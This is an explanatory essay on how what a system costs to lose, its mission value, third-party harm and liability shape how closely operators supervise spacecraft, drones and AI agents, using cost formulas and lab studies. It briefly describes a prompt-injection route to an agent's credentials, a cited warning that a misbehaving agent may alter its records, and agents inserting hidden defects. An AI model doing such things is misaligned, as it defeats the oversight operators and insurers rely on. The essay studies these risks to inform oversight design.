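# How the cost of losing a system shapes how much autonomy operators grant it

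## What can be lost, and what counts as oversight

People watch some automated systems constantly and leave others to run for years with little supervision. The operator who puts a system to work must set its autonomy, meaning how much it may decide and do without a new human decision. A common guess is that operators base this on what the system would cost to lose, so they watch expensive machines closely and let cheap ones run alone. Whether this is true has become a more pressing question with AI agents, which are AI models that can use tools to act, such as by running code or sending messages.

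Europa Clipper and an AI agent are at opposite extremes of what an operator can lose. NASA (2026) reported that Europa Clipper, a probe on its way to Jupiter's icy moon Europa, swung past Earth on 3 December 2026 at an altitude of 2,006 miles. It is the only one in existence, belongs to a $5.2 billion mission and will reach Jupiter in 2030, according to ABC News' *NASA's Europa Clipper buzzes Earth on its way to Jupiter* (2026). If an AI agent crashes, its user can start another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges 8 cents per hour of an agent's running time, plus a charge for the text the model reads and writes, according to its price list, *Pricing*. An hour of coding in which Claude Opus 5.5 reads 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) and writes 15,000 comes to 58 cents.

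### Replacement, mission and harm to others

Replacement cost is the cost of replacing a lost system with an equivalent one. Mission loss is the value of the work left undone when the system fails. Third-party harm is the damage the system does to people, property or data outside it. One failure can cause all three, in very different amounts.

Europa Clipper's $5.2 billion price covers the mission through the end of its prime phase in 2034, according to The Planetary Society's *Europa Clipper Cost Chart*. That includes years of operations as well as hardware, so a second spacecraft of the same design would presumably cost less. The lost time would be harder to recover. The trip to Jupiter takes nearly six years, and if the probe were lost on arrival, scientists would wait at least that long again for a replacement. Harm to others is barely a concern, because there are no people or property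 near the probe at Jupiter.

The agent's replacement cost is close to nothing, and the other losses depend on the job. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers separated these losses. In an early version, every part of the agent was in one container, a sealed-off software environment, and if the container failed, the whole work session was lost. The engineers compared this container to a pet, which is irreplaceable, and wanted containers to be interchangeable, like cattle. They moved the session log outside the container, so a fresh copy can now pick up from the last recorded event. The change reduced the mission loss rather than the replacement cost, which was already low.

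The old container also put others at risk because it held credentials. An attacker who planted instructions in something the model read could obtain them and start unrestricted sessions. Making the container disposable would not have removed this risk, so Anthropic separately put the credentials out of reach of the code the model writes.

A system that is cheap to restart can still be expensive to run. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that his team's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees". Some heavy users run up bills of more than $150,000 a month. A crash adds little to such a bill unless it wipes out unsaved work on a long task, in which case the money spent on that work is lost.

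Official risk tables don't always separate these losses. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reprints the US military's severity scale, where "catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a monetary loss of $10 million or more. The crash of an empty $10 million aircraft in a desert therefore gets the same grade as one that kills a bystander. NASA rates performance, human safety, assets, schedule and cost separately. If a system with a high military grade gets close attention, nobody can tell from the grade alone whether price or danger was the reason.

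### Who feels the loss

Accountability concerns who must answer for a loss and how it harms them. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a study of what each party to an autonomous system has at risk, conducted by MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government. A regulator risks reputation, job security and public trust. An operator risks job security and the mission, and sometimes personal safety and money. Members of the surrounding community risk their safety, property and finances, but they rarely have any say in how closely someone watches the system.

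Accountability can change what an operator does about damage, though it adds nothing to the total. An engineer whose agent crashes loses a few cents. If the agent deletes a customer's records, the engineer may lose their job. If it harms strangers who never find out the source, the engineer may lose nothing, however large the damage.

### Attritable and expendable

Military planners call a system expendable if its owner means to use it up, like ammunition, and attritable if it is reusable but cheap enough that its owner accepts losing some units. *Attritable Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Milonas, Knight and Hundman, 2024) gives the US Air Force's definitions: an expendable aircraft flies once and is certain to be lost, an attritable one flies between 1 and 100 times and costs $2 million to $20 million, and a "sophisticated" one flies many times, with very low tolerance for loss. Members of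 Congress set different cost caps for drones that accompany crewed jets: $3 million for expendable aircraft, $10 million for attritable ones and $25 million for "exquisite" ones.

In practice, "attritable" describes an attitude to losing a system more than a price range. Milonas and colleagues also apply the term to a small Army reconnaissance drone that starts at about $39,800, far below the Air Force's price floor, and they note that the Pentagon has set no general service life or reliability standard for the category.

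Neither word's plain definition involves supervision. But one list of requirements for attritable systems, from the Air Force's Air University, includes being able to enter service "without dedicated manpower and logistics". Under that definition, finding that few people are assigned to each attritable drone reveals very little about the effect of price, because low staffing is already part of the definition.

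### Two ways to lose an AI system

The first official use of "attritable" that Milonas and colleagues cite is in a 1999 test report on the Predator drone. The Pentagon's testing office described a system that "operates autonomously, is attritable" (under $3.5 million per aircraft) and would not expose sensitive technology if it came down over enemy territory. The testers treated losing the aircraft and losing the secrets inside it as separate losses, a distinction that is also needed for AI models.

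An operator who stops an instance, which is one running copy of a model, loses at most its unsaved work. It is much worse for a developer to lose control of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If a thief copies the weights, the developer can still use the model, but the thief can also run it without paying, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies.

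Anthropic's price list gives some idea of what would be lost if a model's weights were stolen. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but sells Mythos only to organisations it has verified through schemes such as its Cyber Verification Program. Theft of the Mythos weights would give the model to people who had never passed such a check. The two models are also a small example of control differing at the same price, though this is control over who may buy a model, not supervision of a running agent.

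The loss from a restart falls on the customer running the agents, while the loss from a theft of the weights falls on the developer. A company can guard its weights heavily while letting thousands of instances run unsupervised, so strict security around the weights is no evidence that anyone is watching the instances.

### Checks before use and attention during use

"Oversight", like "loss", covers different things. Design assurance means the checks people make on a system before use, such as inspections, tests and reviews. Operational supervision means human attention to the system while it runs. A spacecraft can go through years of testing and still make many of its own decisions in flight.

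Assurance and supervision also cost money in different ways. In NASA's practice, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, engineers qualify a design by testing that it works in the conditions they expect, including the extremes, and then submit the evidence for certification, which is an audit. They do each of these once per design, however many copies they build, so a maker of ten thousand identical drones can spread the cost over the whole fleet. The cost of supervision can't be spread this way, because each drone takes its own hours of watching. When a mission can tolerate less risk (NASA grades its robotic missions from A to D on this), Hobbs and colleagues suggest more rigorous verification as one response, which raises assurance and may leave supervision unchanged.

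Supervision itself takes several forms:

- Approval before each action. The system stops and waits for a person. With AI agents this usually takes the form of an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it.
- Watching with the power to interrupt. The system acts without asking, and a person can stop it.
- Limits set in advance. The operator fixes bounds and software enforces them. While NASA's Curiosity rover drives on Mars, its software checks its state eight times a second and halts the drive if, say, the tilt passes a set limit. AI agents can have an automated check, software that reviews an action and blocks it if it looks harmful. People spend their attention here before the run, which puts this form on the border with design assurance.
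- Review afterwards. A person reads the log or inspects the result. This helps with the next run, but it can't prevent an action that nobody can undo.

Operators often move between these forms of oversight as they gain confidence. The operators of AEGIS, software that selects science targets for Mars rovers, first let it plan a growing number of steps without carrying them out, and only later let it act. How closely people watch a system today may reflect its track record more than its cost.

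The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces attempts to put oversight arrangements on a single scale back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch.

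Definitions of the approver level differ on when the agent must ask for approval, and the difference matters for cheap agents. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, the approver needs to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't get past. The TrustX framework has the agent ask for approval in specified risky situations. An agent that asks only when it is stuck will never ask about a deletion that goes smoothly. The original proposal covers both triggers, failure and high risk, and lists as an open problem how to keep users from losing focus and approving everything. A user who clicks "yes" without reading is formally a supervisor but gives the agent's actions almost no attention.

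### Four explanations and what they predict

How closely operators oversee a system could depend on at least four factors: the price of the system, the value of its mission, the harm it could do to others, and accountability. For many systems, all four would lead to the same level of oversight. An airliner is expensive, does valuable work, can kill hundreds of people and would end careers if it crashed, so the close oversight of airliners can't show which factor matters. Cases where the factors differ sharply are more useful, such as a 58-cent agent with permission to alter a hospital's records, or a billion-dollar probe with nothing nearby to hit.

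| If oversight follows | A cheap system that can do great harm gets | A costly system that can harm only itself gets |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Little oversight | Close oversight |
| Mission value | Little, if someone can simply run the task again; more if the task is urgent or unrepeatable | Close oversight while valuable work remains, less afterwards |
| Third-party harm | Close oversight | Little oversight |
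| Accountability | Close oversight if the operator must answer for the harm, little if strangers absorb it | Close oversight if failure would cost someone a job or a budget, little if the owner answers to nobody |

Price and third-party harm are the easiest pair to tell apart because they have opposite entries in both columns. Price and mission value are harder to separate because people seldom build expensive machines for trivial work. One way to do it is to follow a system as it ages. After Europa Clipper finishes its prime mission, replacing it will still cost a great deal, but much of the work that justified the expense will be done. If its controllers then relax their oversight, mission value explains the change better than price. To isolate accountability, one would look for a case where liability changes but the system and its dangers stay the same.

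More than one explanation can be true, and each may apply to only one kind of oversight. For example, the amount of testing before launch could depend on a system's price, while the attention it gets during operation depends on something else.

### What can pass for an effect of price

Communication delay is the clearest case. Gohd (2026) reports in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone* that a signal now takes 24 hours to reach Voyager 1. If the probe sent a request for permission, the answer would arrive two days later. Hobbs and colleagues list landings, brief flybys and sudden faults as times when a spacecraft has to act before operators on Earth can reply. Distant probes also tend to be expensive, so operators give some of the most expensive machines a lot of autonomy because of the delay. This could hide a tendency to supervise expensive systems closely.

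Reliability can be a reason to grant a system more autonomy or less. Designers make an aircraft attritable partly by accepting lower reliability and a shorter life, which would be a reason to watch it more closely. An expensive system that has passed more tests may be allowed to run unsupervised. People also react strongly to errors. In one study that Hobbs and colleagues cite, a pilot thought a single mistake by the automation would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

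The cost of human labour alone could explain why agents run unsupervised. Supervision is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the attention it takes, and an hour of a software engineer's attention costs far more than 58 cents. But if the agent's price rose tenfold while its work and dangers stayed the same, an hour of supervision would prevent hardly any more damage than before, so operators would have little reason to start supervising it.

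Cheap systems also come in large numbers. Landymore mentions software engineers who run several agents in the background at once, without supervision. Hobbs and colleagues write that the growing number of spacecraft makes it infeasible to staff a control room for each one, and that operators need autonomy so that a few people can manage many satellites. In both cases each system gets less attention, even if the same number of people are watching. An operator who went from one satellite to fifty would have to watch each one less, whatever it cost.

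## What theory predicts about when supervision pays

Whether supervision prevents more loss than it costs depends on four quantities, all for the same hour or the same task:

- c is the cost of the supervision, mostly wages or the user's own time.
- p is the chance that the system makes a harmful error.
- q is the chance that the supervisor catches the error in time to prevent the harm.
- L is the loss if nobody catches it: replacement cost, mission loss and third-party harm added together.

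Without a supervisor, the expected loss is p × L, which is an average over many hours, most of them without an accident. A supervisor who catches a fraction q of the errors lowers it to p × (1 − q) × L. The difference is what supervision saves, so supervision pays when

c < p × q × L

Because p, q and L multiply, supervision saves almost nothing if any of them is close to zero. Watching a billion-dollar probe won't save it if the controller's warning arrives after the crash. The system's price is only one part of L, so price matters a lot for some systems and hardly at all for others.

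### Three invented cases

The figures in this table are invented. The aircraft and the drone fly over empty sea on routine flights, so only the machine can be lost. The agent works on a customer's database.

| System | Its own value | Harm it can do to others | p | q | Saving from supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, per hour | $30 million | None | 0.0001 | 0.5 | $1,500 |
| Drone, per hour | $1,000 | None | 0.05 | 0.5 | $25 |
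| Software agent, per task | $1 | $1 million | 0.0001 | 0.14 | $14 |
| Same agent, less attentive user | $1 | $1 million | 0.0001 | 0.05 | $5 |

Suppose a supervisor costs $100 an hour. Full-time supervision is easily worth the money for the aircraft but not for the drone, whose owner would spend $100 to save $25. One person watching five drones would cost $20 per drone, which would pay if that person still caught more than 40% of the errors. For the agent, $14 buys about eight minutes of attention and $5 buys three, which is enough to justify a quick look at the riskiest steps but not watching an hour-long task from start to finish.

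The agent's own price accounts for about a thousandth of a cent of the $14 that supervision saves. Supervision would save 1.4 cents more if the agent cost $1,000 instead of $1, but $7 less if the agent could do half as much damage.

Even where the machine is the only thing at risk, its price is a poor guide to whether supervision pays unless p is also known. Watching a $5,000 drone as unreliable as the one in the table would save $125 an hour, enough to justify a full-time supervisor, while watching a $1 million aircraft as reliable as the one in the table would save $50 an hour, which is not enough.

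### Whose loss counts

So far every loss counts in full, whoever suffers it. Accountability comes in by giving each part of the loss a weight, which is the share that falls on the decision-maker:

c < p × q × (w₁ × replacement cost + w₂ × mission loss + w₃ × third-party harm)

An owner who pays for everything has a weight of 1 throughout. If the agent's operator bears none of the damage to the customer, w₃ is zero. Reviewing the agent's work is then worth a thousandth of a cent to the operator, although it is worth $14 to everyone together. A weight can also exceed 1. An employee who would lose a $100,000 job for crashing a $1,000 drone has good reason to watch the drone closely, even if the employer would rather they did something else.

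Accountability can also produce supervision that prevents very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish legal responsibility from causal responsibility, which is how much a person's actions influence the outcome. Using information theory to measure causal responsibility, they find that the human share is often low even when the human performs major functions, for example when a person has to decide using only the automated system's output. That person may still be fully responsible in law, a position for which Douer and Meyer mention the term "moral crumple zones". A firm could therefore reduce its own expected loss by putting someone next to a system to take the blame, even with q close to zero, while the total expected loss stayed the same.

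### Published versions of the calculation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers criteria for choosing which functions to automate and how far. The primary criteria are the human operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the risks of its decisions are secondary. In the formula above, the primary criteria mostly affect q, while reliability sets p and the consequences of the decisions set L.

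Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, treated the choice between a human and an automatic monitor as an expected-value problem. Either monitor can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The designer combines the probability of each mistake with the loss it would cause and the underlying chance of failure, then picks the monitor with the better expected value.

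The simple formula omits the cost of false alarms, which adds up when real failures are rare. Suppose the aircraft's supervisor wrongly aborts a flight once every hundred flight hours, at a cost of $20,000 each time. That adds an average of $200 an hour to the cost of supervision, twice the supervisor's wages.

With AI agents, the alternative to a human reviewer is often an automated check. If a nearly free check stops 80% of harmful errors before the user sees them, the user's review saves $2.80 per task instead of $14. An operator could then sensibly drop the human review, even though the agent's cost and power would be unchanged.

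In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write expected loss as the product of the chance of failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. The second term corresponds to 1 − q. They rate automation from 0 to 1 on three dimensions (who decides, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly people detect failures) and use the highest rating. By this measure, a system that needs human approval still counts as highly automated if the human notices errors too late.

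The paper's main numerical example, also invented, is a lender that uses AI to process 1,000 credit applications a month. Something goes wrong in 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000 on average. With minimal oversight, 85% of failures go uncaught, compared with 15% under human review. Review therefore cuts the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000, and the reviewers cost $100,000. Per application, review costs $100 and saves $1,050 in expected losses.

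Srivastava and Sah find the best level of automation by minimizing the sum of running costs, oversight costs and expected loss. That level falls as failures become more likely or more severe. The sum has no separate term for the cost of replacing the software.

The equations also cover how to split a budget between preventing failures and catching them. Srivastava and Sah conclude that owners of highly automated systems should move money from improving the model to controls on what it does. This follows only if the first dollars spent on controls buy a large improvement. Otherwise, testing is the better investment under the equations, because when nobody is watching, each error that testing removes would have caused the full loss. In their example, a 2012 software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, better testing cuts the expected loss to $45 million, and better oversight cuts it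 to $74 million. A maker who expects a system to run unsupervised therefore has a good reason to spend more on design assurance.

An operator can also review some actions and skip others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost per action when a share a of the actions goes unreviewed:

T(a) = r(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread because the agent builds on its own unreviewed mistakes. If errors don't spread, β is zero, and a person should review every action if h is greater than r and none if h is smaller. If errors do spread, each additional unreviewed action adds more expected harm than the one before, and the best share to leave unreviewed can lie between none and all, at (r − h) / (2βh). With β at 1.5 and h at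 about 0.3 of r, that share is 0.78, so a person should review about a fifth of the actions even though a typical action isn't worth reviewing on its own.

The formula isn't based on measured values, and it assumes that a reviewer catches every error. If reviewers miss some errors, the all-or-nothing test compares r with q × h. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats the timing of review as a similar problem, choosing the stages at which a person corrects the work so that the combined burden of errors and review effort is as small as possible.

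### Operators who cannot pay for the harm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how much care people take when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell showed that under strict liability, where people pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and above that point care increases with assets.

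Suppose the operator of the hypothetical agent has $50,000, a twentieth of the damage from an error. The operator can't lose more than that, so a review that catches 14% of errors is worth 70 cents to it instead of $14. That pays for about 25 seconds of a reviewer's attention.

A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because anyone who took due care owes nothing. If a court accepted the same review as due care, the operator would avoid its entire expected payment of $5 per task, so it would be willing to pay up to $5 for the review. Under strict liability, the review would reduce that payment by only 14%.

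Shavell's model treats care as effort, like paying attention while driving, but a hired supervisor costs money. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002), which builds on work by Beard, shows that this difference can lead operators to take too much care instead of too little. Money spent on care is no longer there for victims to claim, so an operator who might go bankrupt in effect gets a discount on care equal to the chance of an accident. For a single task with a one in 10,000 chance of an accident, the discount is trivial. Over 10,000 such tasks, the chance of at least one accident is about 63%, and an operator might spend too much on supervision because it would probably lose the money anyway. At low levels of wealth, though, operators still take too little care, as in Shavell's model.

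The price of a system therefore affects supervision indirectly. A company that buys a $30 million aircraft usually has substantial assets that a court could take. Almost anyone can rent an agent for a dollar, including people who could never pay for the damage it might do. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a "classic judgment-proof problem", because providers are often young companies with little money. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service.

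Shavell's proposed remedies include compulsory insurance, minimum assets, direct safety regulation and making a richer party, such as an employer, liable as well. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums to match. If they can't, it makes matters worse, because a fully insured operator gains nothing by being careful. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) adds that such requirements can also shut out people with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile.

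There is evidence from outside AI that the problem is real. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for frontier AI, cites studies of environmental liability that found a strong judgment-proof effect, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. To insure AI agents, an insurer would need to know whether anyone reads the approval prompts. The agent's own logs may not be enough to show this, since *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) warns that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its records. It proposes that providers register specific promises about what their agents will not do.

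### Copies that fail together

Suppose an owner flies 1,000 of the drones in this example. If they fail independently, the owner loses about 50 an hour, worth $50,000. If they share a software flaw and all fail under the same conditions, the owner loses all 1,000 in one hour out of twenty and none in the other nineteen. The average loss is the same, so the formula still gives $25 for each drone. But an owner who has budgeted to lose 50 drones an hour may go out of business after losing all 1,000 at once.

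A shared flaw can also make supervision much more valuable. If the crashes are spread over several minutes, one person who notices the first few can ground the rest. With q at 0.5 for the whole fleet, that person saves almost $25,000 an hour, so a single supervisor is well worth the cost even though one per drone would not be. If all the drones fail in the same second, nobody can react in time, so only design assurance can help.

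AI agents are especially exposed to this because so many run on the same few models, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), one malicious prompt or unusual case can cause every agent built on the same model to fail, and their agreement can then make the wrong answer look reliable.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running a total of 23 models, wrote 48 versions of one program. Many versions failed in the same places.

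Better models may make this worse. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. When the agents received misleading information, market prices strayed five to seven times as far as with random noise alone. The study doesn't establish whether the pattern holds outside finance.

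Correlated errors weaken two of the earlier arguments. An automated check that shares the agent's blind spots will miss the errors that most need catching, so adding one may reduce the saving from human review by less than the 80% example suggests. Correlated errors can also make an operator judgment-proof. An operator with $50,000 can compensate the victim if one agent does $1,000 of damage, but if 1,000 copies do the same damage on the same day, the victims lose $1 million and the operator can pay only a twentieth of it.

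### Limits instead of supervision

An operator can also reduce L by restricting what the system can reach. If the invented agent works on a copy of the database and can damage at most $1,000 worth of work, the expected loss falls from $100 per task to 10 cents. Human review at q = 0.14 then saves about a cent per task, so it isn't worth paying for. The restriction saves $99.90 per task, seven times as much as the reviewer did, and the operator sets it up only once.

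Anthropic's engineers reduced third-party harm by putting credentials out of reach of the code the company's model writes. An agent may therefore run unsupervised because it is cheap, because its operator is careless, or because it can't do much damage. Only the last is a good reason, and an observer has to check the agent's permissions to know whether it applies.

Limits have drawbacks too. An agent that can only work on a copy can't fix the real database, so someone has to approve and apply its changes. A limit can also be flawed, in which case L is larger than the operator thinks. Many designs combine limits with supervision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that agents do routine work without review inside a declared "envelope" and stop for human review at points fixed in advance. The software that coordinates them can also trigger a review if it detects unusual behaviour or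 rising costs. With fewer requests to read, the reviewer has a better chance of noticing the bad ones.

### Unknown risks and inattentive people

The worked cases assume that the operator knows p, but nobody knows it for a new system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing can't cover everything an agent might do, because people build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, and that thorough testing costs more than most operators can afford. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000. At $1 a run, an agent's developer could afford that more easily than an aircraft maker could afford 30,000 flight hours, but the result would apply only to tasks like those tested.

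Accidents are a poor basis for estimating p, the chance of failure. Srivastava and Sah put it at 98% in the Knight Capital case, by dividing the actual loss of $440 million by their estimates of the firm's exposure and of the chance that a failure would do harm. This treats the loss on one very bad day as the average loss. They would have got the same figure if the true chance had been one in a thousand. Uncertainty about p is also a reason to supervise a new system for a while, because the operator learns how often it fails. The formula leaves out this benefit because it treats each hour separately.

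A supervisor's q can also fall as the number of requests rises. In the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. The model includes fatigue but involved no human subjects. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. If extra requests reduced the invented user's catch rate from 14% to 5%, each review would save $5 instead of $14.

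Supervisors may also overestimate q. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants were often highly confident while missing these defects. An operator who relied on that confidence would spend time on supervision that catches much less than they believe. Testers can measure q by inserting dangerous commands into an agent's requests and counting how many the user stops.

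Finally, people may not weigh losses in this way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers who use coding agents, 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets, and 62% about unsafe commands. Developers who knew of more incidents had 2.76 times the odds of approving requests without close review, after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The formula predicts that they would review requests more closely. The adjustment doesn't cover how much damage each agent could do, so some of these developers may have skipped close review because they had little to lose.

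## Laboratory experiments on stakes, accountability and reliance

Laboratory experiments can test whether higher stakes make people supervise machines more closely. Researchers can give everyone the same task and the same machine and change only the consequences of a mistake. Surveys can't isolate this effect, because people with more to lose often use different systems and do different work. Most of the experiments measure reliance, which is how far someone lets automation do a job without checking it or stepping in. Someone who relies less on a system either supervises it more closely or doesn't give it the job.

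### Checking and stepping in

In one experiment, 65 people in virtual-reality headsets played operators repairing a transmitter on another planet. They had to cross a ramp that the atmosphere could damage, so they first had to work out the atmospheric conditions and choose a protective coating. If they chose the wrong one, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't turn back in time fell. Everyone worked at two heights, half a metre and 70 metres. An automated aid gave 34 people a full diagnosis and the recipe for the coating. It only narrowed down the possibilities for the other 31, who had to take readings themselves.

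The experimenters told everyone to verify the aid's diagnosis, and recorded what share of the necessary readings each person took. People who got the full diagnosis took fewer readings than the others, who had no choice but to check. Working at height made the first group check more, and the gap shrank from 0.94 standard deviations near the ground to 0.69 at 70 metres. They also spent about 10% longer on each repair at 70 metres (42.6 seconds instead of 38.7). Their extra checks found no errors because the aid was always right, which the experimenters hadn't told them.

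The experimenters treated three people who never checked the aid as outliers and left them out of the analysis. This makes the participants look more careful than they were, and an employer would probably want to know about such people most of all.

Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, put money at stake instead. Thirty people received $50 each and played a seven-minute air-defence game in which each person controlled four drones and an automated partner controlled four more. The participant and the partner each had a zone to defend. One group would lose $10 for scoring below a set level, and the other would lose $40. Participants with $40 at stake entered the partner's zone more often to shoot down enemies themselves. Fewer enemies got through in this group, but its scores weren't significantly higher.

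The scoring rules may explain this. When a red enemy entered the partner's zone, participants earned 50 points if the partner destroyed it, earned 30 if they destroyed it themselves, and lost 30 if it got through. Even for a participant who never missed, stepping in raised the expected score only if the partner had more than a 25% chance of letting the enemy through. The threshold was the same for orange enemies. Some of the extra interventions were probably against enemies that the partner would have stopped anyway. Shaw concludes that people with a lot at stake may rely on automation too little and add to their own workload for no benefit.

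*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, Satterfield's dissertation from the same university, seems to include this experiment but reaches a more cautious conclusion. Its findings on whether trust falls as risk rises were mixed, though trust did fall after people saw the automation fail in training.

One machine's failures can also affect trust in others that work perfectly. In another of Shaw's experiments, 161 students supervised four drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy, and could check each label against a photograph. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Those who didn't know the accuracy rates trusted and checked all four about equally. If owners of cheap drone fleets behave the same way, a few bad units could lead them to supervise the whole fleet more closely, or to supervise the bad units too little.

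### Refusing the better algorithm

People can also deny a machine autonomy by giving the job to a human. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked participants to choose between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. Participants earned €4 for a success, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average. Some participants faced grave cases (driving passengers, reading MRI scans or evaluating criminal case files), and others faced less serious ones (matching dating partners, picking recipes or forecasting the weather). Participants rejected the algorithm more often in the grave cases, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

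People may have other reasons for treating a car differently from a recipe. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, therefore kept the task the same and varied the stakes. They asked 150 students to choose, on behalf of a company, between a management consultant and a computer program, again with success rates of 60% and 70% respectively. Half the students read that a bad decision would barely affect the company, and half that it could destroy it. Students in both groups earned €1 for a success. When little was at stake, 13 of 75 students (17%) chose the consultant, compared with 23 of 75 (31%) when the company's survival was at stake.

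This evidence is weaker than it looks, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eighteen if the stakes made no difference (p = 0.056). The effect also comes entirely from the 99 business students, of whom 12% chose the consultant at low stakes and 36% at high stakes. Among the other 51 students, the share fell from 30% to 21%. The earlier paper by Filiz and colleagues also cites an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied the harm an algorithm's error would cause, such as wrongly denying someone a loan, and found no effect on aversion to algorithms.

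If the effect is real, high stakes can lead people to give the job to the consultant, which raises the chance of failure from 30% to 40% and so increases the expected loss.

### Trust is different from reliance

Other experiments seem to show people turning towards automation as risk rises. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) asked 40 people to choose routes for a military convoy using advice from a person and an automated map. They varied the likelihood of an attack to create three levels of risk. Participants followed the human adviser less when the risk was highest, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But the adviser gave no reasons and, in the most dangerous scenario, always contradicted the record of past attacks, so participants may simply have followed the better evidence.

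*In Automation We Trust* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) built on this experiment by measuring trust. In a related convoy experiment with 126 participants, trust in the human adviser rose with perceived risk.

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, asked 40 people to keep a simulated aircraft on course while watching engine gauges. An alarm helped with the gauges, but 30% of its warnings were false. The researchers told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, a threat never carried out. When the steering was difficult, this group rated the alarm's performance at 48.5 on average, compared with 42.8 in the group that faced no threat. When the steering was easy, the ratings were almost the same (45.2 and 46.3). The threat had no clear effect on where people looked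 or how many errors they made.

Higher stakes changed what people did more often than what they said:

| Experiment | What people did at higher stakes | What they said at higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual heights | Checked a full diagnosis more | Trust about the same |
| Shaw | Stepped in more often | Not reported |
| Lyons and Stokes | Followed the human adviser less | Intended to rely on each source about as much |
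| Sato and colleagues | No clear change | Trusted the alarm more, but only when busy |
| Filiz and colleagues (2026) | Chose the human expert more, with borderline significance | Not measured |

A person can trust a system as much as before and still check it more, because a mistake would now cause a larger loss. In the formula for when supervision is worthwhile, L has risen while the person's estimate of p has stayed the same. Trust questionnaires mostly measure beliefs about p, so they can miss an effect of stakes on supervision.

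Trust may also have little influence on behaviour when nothing is at stake. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, studied 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft with an alarm system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. People in the high-risk group faced a longer session if they did badly. More false alarms made people less likely to respond to the alarm, but trust helped explain this effect only in the high-risk group. An experiment without stakes could therefore find that people distrust a system but follow it anyway because following it is easier.

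The experiments also measure different decisions. Filiz and colleagues asked who should do a job, while the virtual heights experiment measured how carefully people checked a machine that was already doing it. People often rely heavily on an algorithm's advice but resist handing over the decision entirely. So an operator could refuse to let an AI agent act alone in a high-stakes case but then approve almost everything it proposes.

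### Workload

A busy operator may rely on automation even when the stakes are high, because checking takes attention away from other work. In the formula, a heavier workload raises c, the cost of supervision, which can cancel out the effect of an increase in L.

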